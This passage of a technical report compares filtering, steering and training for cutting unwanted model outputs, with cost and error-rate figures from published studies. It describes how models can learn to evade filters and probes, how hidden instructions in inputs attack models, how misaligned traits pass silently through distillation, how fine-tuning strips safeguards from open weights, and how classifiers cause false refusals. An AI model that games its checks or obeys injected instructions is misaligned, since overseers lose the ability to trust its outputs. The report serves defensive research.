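A developer can also steer a model during fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. If those examples would teach the model an unwanted trait, the developer adds the trait's direction to the activations during training. Because the trait is already present in the activations, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends.

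*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tests preventative steering on three models and compares it with ordinary steering during use. Steering during use cut sycophancy and hallucination from starting rates of 4% to 34% to below 6%. The text stayed coherent, except that steering Llama against hallucination lowered its coherence score to 40%.

Steering during training removed much less of the trait. Fine-tuning without steering raised the traits to between 89% and 100%, and the strongest steering left them between 28% and 95%. General knowledge and coherence stayed about the same, but steering for hallucination lowered compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, by 39 to 85 percentage points. The hallucination examples had probably weakened the models' refusals, so steering may have only undone part of that damage.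 Steering for sycophancy had smaller effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer.

These figures can't show which method is better. Steering during use started from the original models, while steering during training had to counteract examples that taught the trait. The safety tests covered only steering during training, and each result comes from a single run.

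### Adding a filter

Steering and filtering combine well because steering lowers the odds before filtering, and the filter then multiplies those lower odds by m/(1 − f), as before.

Suppose steering cuts p from 95% to 50%. The odds of an unwanted answer before filtering then fall from 19:1 to 1:1, so the unwanted share after the example filter falls from 49% to 4.8%. The average number of draws falls from 10.3 to 1.9. Either method alone would leave about half of the answers unwanted. At such a high base rate, much weaker steering would still help. If it lowered p by only 12 points, to 83%, the unwanted share after filtering would be 20%.

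Whether this is worth the damage depends on how much harm an unwanted answer does. Let an acceptable answer be worth 1 and an unwanted one cost H, and let d be the share of each acceptable answer's value that steering destroys. Write u₀ for the unwanted share after the filter alone and u₁ for the share after both. Ignoring the cost of draws, steering is worthwhile if

(u₀ − u₁) × (1 + H) > d × (1 − u₁)

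The left side is the gain from replacing unwanted answers with acceptable ones, and the right side is the loss of quality in the acceptable answers.

| Base rate before and after steering | Unwanted, filter alone | Unwanted, both | Largest d worth accepting, H = 1 | Largest d worth accepting, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 50% | 49% | 4.8% | 93% | Any |
| 20% to 10% | 1.2% | 0.56% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
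| 1% to 0.5% | 0.051% | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.28% |

At a base rate of 95%, steering is worthwhile even if it does a lot of damage. At 1%, almost any damage outweighs the gain unless unwanted answers are extremely harmful. At 20%, a stricter filter is probably better, because the strict setting described earlier leaves even fewer unwanted answers (0.31%) and does not make the acceptable ones worse.

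When base rates differ between prompts, the developer can confine steering to the prompts that need it. The system can make the first two attempts without steering and turn it on only if the filter rejects both. In the earlier mixture, 1% of prompts are bad, with a base rate of 99%. With the filter alone and no limit on attempts, 0.84% of requests get an unwanted answer. If steering lowers the base rate on the bad prompts to 50%, this falls to 0.14%, and only about one good prompt in 8,000 gets a steered answer.

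As with capping, this assumes that the filter's miss rate, m, stays the same. Steering might remove the obvious cases and leave the subtle ones, which would raise m. If steering cuts p from 95% to 50%, a rise in m from 5% to 9.5% cancels the whole gain. If it cuts p from 1% to 0.5%, a doubling of m does the same.

*ARGUS* (2025) describes a defence against instructions hidden in images and other inputs. A probe detects attacks, steering pushes the model away from obeying them, and a second check replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker. That second check reuses a probe on the activations, which steering has just changed. If steering changes the probe's output without stopping the behaviour, the check will miss the failure. A filter that reads only the finished text avoids this particular problem.

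## What can training do that filtering cannot?

Steering works only while the system keeps changing the model's activations, and a filter can block only the outputs sent through it. Training changes the weights, so its effect stays with the model wherever it runs. In the simplest form of training, the developer samples many outputs from the model, uses a filter to select the acceptable ones, and trains the model to imitate them.

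### The same target

Imitation training adjusts the weights to raise the average of ln π_θ(y) over the examples, where π_θ is the new model. Accepted outputs come from π*, the distribution that resampling produces, and for them

average of ln π_θ(y) = average of ln π*(y) − KL(π* ‖ π_θ)

Training can't change the first term on the right. The divergence is smallest when π_θ = π*, so a perfectly trained model would write on its first attempt what resampling returns after several attempts.

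Such a model would also copy the filter's mistakes. With the example filter (m = 5%, f = 1%) and p = 20%, 1.2% of the accepted citations are invented, so 1.2% of the trained model's citations would be invented too. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same output, running it on the new model would remove nothing, because the model writes only what the filter accepts. Training would have lowered p from 20% to 1.2% and raised m from 5% to 100%. Real training falls short of this ideal, so the filter still catches some invented citations, but the reductions from training and filtering don't multiply.

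Reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence leads to a similar place. Its ideal result gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes that resampling can produce exactly this distribution if it accepts each output with probability

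e^((r(y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. The paper is about diffusion models, but the result holds for any distribution. If the reward is 1 for outputs that the filter accepts and 0 for the rest, this rule keeps every accepted output and lets a rejected one through with probability e^(−1/β), which is 0.7% at β = 0.2. As β shrinks, the rule turns into ordinary resampling, in line with the proof by Dorner and colleagues.

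Resampling searches for a good output on every request, while training does the search once in advance, which researchers call *amortisation*. Sometimes only training is possible. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice assistant that can't use best-of-n because it would have to finish several candidate replies before speaking the first word. The researchers instead took the assistant's lowest-scoring turns from real dialogues, sampled alternatives from the same model, and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring alternative over the lowest-scoring one.

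*BOND* (2024) also trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the original. However, the developer can repeat the training. The best of four outputs that are each the best of four is the best of 16, so five perfect rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Over-optimisation builds up in the same way. The model would give unwanted answers 64% of the time after five rounds with the earlier scorer, which ranks one convincing fake per thousand outputs above everything else.

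A developer who plans to keep using best-of-n can also train the model for it by rewarding the output that selection returns. Only one of the n candidates then has to be good, so the others can vary. The model may do worse without the selection step.

### Where the examples run out

The argument for a shared target covers only the training prompts. On other prompts, the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from the examples. A model trained on real computer science citations might also become more careful about medical ones, or it might learn to name a few famous computer scientists regardless of the question. A filter doesn't generalise in this way, although its error rates can change on new material.

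Safe examples are also scarcest for the prompts that most often produce unsafe answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) drew 50 candidate answers to each harmful prompt and trained on a preferred safe answer paired with a worse one. They dropped any prompt for which none of the 50 answers was safe. A prompt that produces unsafe answers 99% of the time would be dropped 61% of the time (0.99^50), while one that produces them 20% of the time would practically never be dropped.

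At the other extreme, a rare behaviour provides almost no training signal. Completely removing a one-in-a-million behaviour raises the probability of every other output by a factor of only 1.000001, a change far too small to learn from examples. Reinforcement learning is also limited, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces that output during training (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*). If training draws 100,000 outputs, a one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 90% chance of never appearing. Training on other outputs may still affect it indirectly, if the model generalises from similar mistakes. As training makes mistakes rarer, it also leaves fewer examples to learn from.

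Zhao and colleagues get round this by training a second model to produce bad outputs, then lowering the main model's probability of writing them. The methods for measuring very low base rates use a second model in much the same way. They tested the idea on DistilGPT2, a small model, by having it complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The outputs were so short that they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word or other listed term. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while the new method kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward. The new method took about twice the computation per training step, so they gave it half as many steps.

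A filter has a clear advantage here because, if its miss rate stays the same, it reduces the odds of an unwanted output by the same factor no matter how rare the behaviour is.

### Learning to satisfy the filter

Unlike resampling, training on a filter's decisions can change the ratio of missed unwanted outputs to accepted good ones. If every accepted output gets a reward of 1 and there is no KL penalty, a model that writes only unwanted outputs the filter misses gets the same reward as one that writes only good outputs the filter accepts. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn. For instance, the citation checker that Xu and colleagues built accepts a title that closely matches a real one, so a model could learn to invent works whose titles differ from real titles by one word.

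This failure looks like success because the acceptance rate rises towards 100%. To detect it, the developer needs a second check that was not used in training.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, with rewards from probes that read activations. A filter of this kind seems especially easy to defeat, since training can change the activations themselves. They had Gemma write long answers to questions in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, then picked out the factual claims and labelled each as supported or hallucinated. They used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim is false.

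When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for readability and staying on topic.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore earn a higher reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write text that produces misleading activations in the frozen copy.

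The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Starting from 100 false claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Step | False claims removed | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model writes the answers | 10 | 90 |
| The system places corrections in the answer as the model writes | 35 | 55 |
| The corrections fix the flagged claims themselves | 13 | 42 |

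The largest part of the 58% came from the model having its own corrections in context. After a retraction, it made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. For each correction, the system also sampled 32 candidates and used the reward probes to choose among them, so the 58% includes the effect of a form of best-of-n sampling.

Training alone achieved a 10% reduction. The trained model with corrections kept outside its answers achieved a 31% reduction. The original model, without the training, did about as well when it used the probes and had corrections placed in its answers. Most of the benefit depends on a check that has to run during every answer.

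That check also performed worse in use than in validation, where the probe that judges claims had separated true from false ones well. With corrections in the text, the system caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. With corrections kept outside the text, it caught 61%. It therefore missed about 40% of false claims, and a filter with that miss rate can reduce the odds of an unwanted output by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The model corrected 22% of the false claims that the system caught, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

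The probes' main advantage was their price. Calculating the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in computing. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. These amounts don't include the rest of the training.

Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned to evade the probes. Its corrections improved during training when Gemini graded them separately from the probes. But Gemini had also produced the labels for the probes, with the same prompts and tools, so this test would miss any mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, but its general knowledge score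 fell by two points. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might lead the model to evade the probes.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

*Unlearning* means training a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, for example because someone has asked a company to delete their personal information. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) examines whether simple prompts and filters can do the same job. One test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had learned the answers, and the task was to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors.

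Prompting the model to forget certain authors had no effect, so the researchers filtered its answers. The table reports the filter's miss rates and false-block rates. The false-block rates may be slightly too high because they count any wrong answer about the other authors as a block.

| Filter | 2 authors (m / f) | 10 authors (m / f) | 20 authors (m / f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer is about a listed author | 5% / 0.2% | 2.5% / 0.4% | 7.8% / 0.5% |
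| Llama 2 7B, asked the same | 17.5% / 24.7% | 0.5% / 90.1% | 7.5% / 78.8% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained classifier layer | 3% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 3% / 7% |
| Search for the author's name | 0% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 8% / 0% |

The fine-tuning methods tested in TOFU struggled to make a model forget the chosen authors while keeping it useful, though the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The name search's success is due as much to the test as to filtering, because nearly every question names exactly one author. Filtering a subject with no such keyword would be harder.

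Fine-tuning lowered accuracy more than filtering did on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Filtering outputs doesn't work on this test because a single letter doesn't show whether an answer is dangerous, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions and told the model to answer flagged ones incorrectly. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%. RMU, a fine-tuning method that makes a model unlearn dangerous material by scrambling its activations on such text, lowered accuracy to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. But RMU also cut accuracy on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, compared with 48.2% for the filter.

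These comparisons assume that users can reach the model only through an API, so every answer passes through the filter, and that they ask ordinary questions without trying to evade it. Thaker and colleagues argue that API access is the natural assumption for deleting personal data, because unlearning can't remove the data from copies of the weights that a company has already published. They note that fine-tuning, like filtering, can fail under attack.

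### When anyone can run the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filter, so any protection has to be in the weights. Users can also train the model further, which removes most protections. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo the protection existing methods provide.

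Their alternative was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents from the *pretraining* data, the text from which a model first learns. (Researchers call this data filtering, but the filter acts on training text, not on the model's outputs.) They tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. A keyword search set aside documents with at least two suspect terms. In one version, the researchers removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

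The models trained on filtered data, which had 6.9 billion parameters, scored close to chance on the biology part of WMDP when they had to complete an answer without seeing options. Their general abilities were unaffected. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best protections added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly weakened *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects, but it did not restore the missing knowledge to the models trained on filtered data.

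Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still a modest effort for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good training text may be the greater obstacle, and note that producing the WMDP data cost over $200,000. Their models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

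A document can be mostly harmless and still teach something unwanted. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on the full data needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model. When they removed whole documents instead, it needed about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

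When the largest models were fine-tuned on medical text, the model that had never seen the medical tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as the RMU model did.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know, but the result depends on how its training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions. The model whose data had medical tokens replaced with a placeholder refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained without whole medical documents generalised badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would also explain why it was worse at telling one medical field from another.

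Removing training data works for knowledge, but probably much less well for habits. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to misuse. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. Inventing citations is also a habit, and removing knowledge could make it worse. Some of Rathi and Radford's models answered medical questions with fluent falsehoods, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

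### When filtered outputs become training data

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, a practice called *distillation*. Even if a filter makes those outputs acceptable to read, they may still be unsafe to train on.

The evidence comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on these numbers. The student started from the same weights as the teacher but did not receive the instruction. It became fonder of owls, although the numbers never mentioned them. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a format check had already discarded 23% to 38% of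 the number data. Traits also transferred through code and written reasoning, and the traits that transferred included misaligned behaviour.

A better filter would not have helped, because no single sequence of numbers is unwanted. The trait lies in small differences in how often the teacher picks each number, and a filter that judges one output at a time can't detect them. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of such a teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

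Ordinary prose can also carry a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases that had passed strict checks for preserving the original meaning. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

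The effect is fragile, though. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA training, which adds a small set of weights. It was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights, and it vanished when training could change all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training. The proof by Cloud and colleagues is consistent with this because it covers the direction of one small step, not the size of the final effect. But Cloud's team also found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so developers can't assume that commercial training is free of it.

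Egan and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require the developer to know what the trait is. The developer has the teacher generate data for several different tasks, trains a copy of the student on each, and compares the changes in the weights. Skills should affect some copies more than others, while a hidden trait should change all of them by about the same amount. Removing the shared change suppressed the students' animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method always finds some shared change, even when there is no trait, so the developer has to exaggerate the change and check which topics start to appear in the model's outputs.

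A model can pick up a trait from a judge's scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small student models (1 to 2 billion parameters) to write lists of numbers or invented syllables. The reward came from a judge with a favourite animal, and the student saw none of the judge's text. In 17 of 46 experiments, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the student's answers often stayed the same. When the judge favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's answers did take on some of those qualities.

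When a developer trains a model on a filter's verdicts, the model behind the filter matters as well as the filter's error rates. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of traits from judges in a different model family, and the evidence for transfer between families through text is mixed. Two sensible precautions are to take the judge or the training data from a different family, and to test the model that wrote the data, since its traits may be easier to find in the model than in the data.

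### When acceptable outputs are scarce

Resampling and training on accepted outputs both work poorly if the model almost never produces an acceptable output. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because without rewarded outputs there is nothing to reinforce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can in principle reach a target that would require impractically many samples to reach by resampling. But in its small test cases, the reward for every output was known exactly, so training did not depend on sampling a good output by chance.

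Training can also use examples that the model didn't write itself. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 92.5% of a set of harmful requests, according to the classifier Llama Guard. They trained it on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with safe answers written by another version of the model that already had safety training. Afterwards, 35.6% of its answers were unsafe.

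With the example filter applied at these base rates, 38% of the answers that pass would be unsafe before training, and it would take 8.3 draws on average to get an answer that passes. After training, 2.7% would be unsafe, and it would take 1.5 draws. The real improvement may be smaller, because the share of answers with usable harmful details fell only from 27.5% to 20.8%. This suggests that many of the answers Llama Guard flagged were probably of little practical use to begin with.

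### How long trained refusals last

Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens when a developer trains a safe model further, for instance to teach it a new task. They trained three models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless instructions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

| Model | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning |
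|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3% | 86.8% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safest model lost the most because models learn refusals as a fixed phrase with little connection to the request. Half of one Llama model's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In a test on Llama 3 8B, a fixed refusal produced a gradient on the last layer's weights about eight times as large as that of a natural answer explaining the problem with the request. An arbitrary fixed sentence produced a gradient nearly as large as the refusal's. A model learns such a phrase quickly, and later training overwrites it just as easily.

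Training on safe answers that suit the request helped only a little. Mistral's rate after the harmless fine-tuning was 71.3% instead of 75.4%. Answers that were more natural for the original model tended to last longer, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model but only 0.28 across all models.

Fine-tuning the model doesn't change a separate filter, but the higher base rate lets more harmful answers get past it. If the example filter had been checking Mistral's answers, the share of passed answers that were harmful would have risen from 0.003% to 13%. A developer who relies on trained refusals has to measure p again after every later round of training, even if the new examples look harmless.

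## What do filtering, steering and training cost?

Measuring p again after every round of training takes time and labelled outputs, which a developer can easily forget to count when comparing training with a filter. The main drawbacks of each method are as follows.

| Cost | Filter with resampling | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra generation | 1/a draws per answer | None | None |
| Running a check | On every output drawn | Only if a probe controls the steering | None |
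| Delay | Waiting for checks and redraws | Almost none | None |
| False blocks | A redraw, or a lost answer if the system refuses | None | None, but the model may learn to refuse too often |
| Lost capability | None | On every steered answer | Possible on every answer |
| One-off work | Building and testing the filter | Finding a direction, layer and strength | Examples, training and new tests |

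Steering needs very little computation. Adding αv at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8,000 operations per token, while the model itself needs about 16 billion. The main drawback of steering is lost capability. In Raj's tests, it lowered accuracy on school maths by 10 points.

### The price of one answer

Let c be the cost of drawing one output and v the cost of checking it. The system pays both for every draw and needs 1/a draws on average, so

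cost per answer = (c + v)/a

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Bonggolto, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At those prices, a 500-token request and a 100-token answer cost half a cent each, so c = $0.01.

A filter can be far cheaper than the model it checks. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, lists gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. If this filter reads the request, the answer and a written policy of 1,000 tokens, then writes 300 tokens of reasoning, v is about $0.0002, or 2% of c. With p = 20% and the example error rates, an answer costs about $0.0127, which is $0.0027 more than c, and redraws account for most of the difference.

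Redraws add much less to the cost of filtering when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. Almost all of the cost would come from running the filter on the other 99,991 responses and from any of those it wrongly blocked.

### Anthropic's filters, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the downsides of using filters in production. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop Claude from giving detailed help with weapons such as nerve agents. Language models wrote the training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which was far too much for real use.

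The improved version used two smaller classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. It reduced the success rate of a set of test attacks from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 more refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so input made up 97% of the tokens the classifiers read. The overhead would be lower for an application with short prompts and long answers, because generating a token with the main model costs much more than reading it with a small classifier.

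Long inputs also make retries relatively cheap. At Astra's prices, an exchange of that average size would cost about $0.22, with only $0.03 of that for the output. If the system can reuse its processing of the prompt, a retry costs little more than $0.03.

Later in 2025, Anthropic tried building classifiers that reuse computations Claude already performs. It reported on its Alignment Science Blog that one such classifier, which added one layer's worth of computation, detected slightly more than a separate classifier with about 25% overhead. The result came from stored test prompts, and the researchers recommended testing the classifier against people who adapt to it before relying on it.

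In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then compared four complete systems. The first is their own version of the 2025 design. The second replaces that design's two classifiers with one that checks the output together with the input. The third is a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The fourth uses a probe as that first classifier.

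| System | Compute used by the filters | Refusals in production | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The compute column sets the first system to 100 and excludes the compute used to run Claude. The researchers' main claim, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the last system with the second (150/3.5 is about 43). The reduction is about 29-fold against the first system and 8-fold against the cascade.

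Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% relative to the model itself, based on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the earlier numbers, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the researchers' own version of the older system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two middle systems refused less than the final one. The systems ran at different times and protected different models, so small differences in their refusal rates mean little.

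The 0.05% figure comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes every exchange the system flagged, harmful or not, so the false-block rate f can't be much above 0.05%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. If the final system had been as weak as the cascade, they would still have had about a 50% chance of finding one or none.

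Reducing false blocks can be worth more than reducing computing overhead. With c = $0.01, cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves $0.0023 per response. Cutting refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% prevents 3.3 refusals per 1,000 responses. If all of those refusals were mistakes and each lost answer was worth $1 to the user, preventing them would be worth $0.0033 per response.

### How a cascade saves money

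Let v₁ and v₂ be the costs of the two stages, and e the share of outputs that the first stage escalates to the second. The average cost of a check is

v = v₁ + e × v₂

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average check therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second classifier, with 33% going to the first stage and 10% to the second. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total because it runs on all traffic.

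Costs fell from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4, only partly because of the cascade. Newer models and a more efficient set-up had already made the second-stage classifier three times cheaper than its predecessor. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula gives with these rounded figures.

The first stage can raise many false alarms, because the second stage checks them before anyone sees a refusal. But the second stage never checks unwanted outputs that the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage uses little compute and has m = 1% and f = 10%, and the example filter (m = 5%, f = 1%) is the second. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses about 6% of unwanted outputs and wrongly blocks 0.1% of acceptable ones. If both stages raise false alarms on the same outputs, the false-block rate could be as high as 1%.

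Requiring an output to pass both filters has the opposite effect. An output in a cascade only has to pass one of the two stages.

Kramár and colleagues used a different kind of cascade for Gemini. Their probe accepts prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, one such cascade cost about 1/50 as much as Flash alone and had a lower weighted error. The margins of error were wide, so the lower error is less certain than the saving. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error.

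OpenAI also uses cascades for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small classifiers find the relevant content, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner reviews it (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). In some launches, this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of total compute, which is about 19% on top of everything else. Anthropic's 23.7% is also measured as an addition, on top of the model's own compute, so it should be compared with the 19%.

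OpenAI has since added classifiers that use the model's activations as input. Its safeguards against cyberattacks for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Users who are wrongly blocked can then get a somewhat worse answer after a short wait, instead of no answer.

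### Why a probe costs so little

A separate classifier must process the whole text again with its own layers. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

A probe starts from activations that the main model has already computed. It multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each:

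2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

That is about 21,000 times fewer than the small classifier needs. Kramár and colleagues also found that their probes cost over 10,000 times less than language models used as classifiers, with comparable accuracy. They note that checking everything with a model as capable as the one being checked could double the total cost.

When the first stage of a cascade costs almost nothing to run, the cascade's total cost depends almost entirely on how much traffic it escalates to the second stage. Anthropic's final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the earlier cascade, the second stage handled 10% of traffic and accounted for 23% of the total cost of 27.8, or about 6.4 units. At that rate, handling 5.5% would cost about 3.5 units, which is the final system's entire cost in the table.

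The probe also made the second stage more accurate. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's score (55% of the weight) with the classifier's (45%). On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either. The probe and the classifier agreed less than two ordinary classifiers did, so each could catch attacks that the other missed. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests.

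Developers still have to train a probe once for each new model, because a probe works only with the activations of the model it was trained on, while a classifier that reads text can check any model.

### Choosing among many samples

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute best-of-n uses to generate answers and to score them. Generating 32 answers to one question from AIME 2025, a maths competition, took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model about 2 × 10^16 operations.

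Scoring those answers with a model of 1.5 billion parameters added only 2% to the computation, because the model read each answer once and returned a single number. A judge as large as the original model, which wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, used over 50% more computation than drawing the answers did, bringing the total to about 2.5 times the computation for drawing alone.

The low-compute scorer wasn't enough by itself. A single answer was right 51.9% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 32 was right 60.8%. Voting, which picks the most common answer without a scorer, gave 66.6%, and combining the votes with the scores gave 69.1%. Voting suits maths, where correct answers match exactly, but is harder to apply to free text.

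The combined method also beat the reasoning judge when both had the same compute budget, up to about the amount needed to generate 35 answers per question. Below that level, sampling more answers helped more than checking them more carefully. With a larger budget, the extra answers helped less and the judge could do better.

### Delay

If a system draws one output at a time, the average wait is 1/a times as long as for a single draw. Drawing several at once shortens the wait, but the developer pays for all of them, including any that the system doesn't need. Montgomery and colleagues timed their model on a single graphics processor (an Nvidia H100):

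| Answers drawn at once | Time to draw them | Time to score them | Time for a reasoning judge to check each twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 0.05 s | 552 s |
| 4 | 288 s | 0.2 s | 657 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 1.7 s | 3,424 s |
| 128 | 5,514 s | 6.7 s | 13,161 s |

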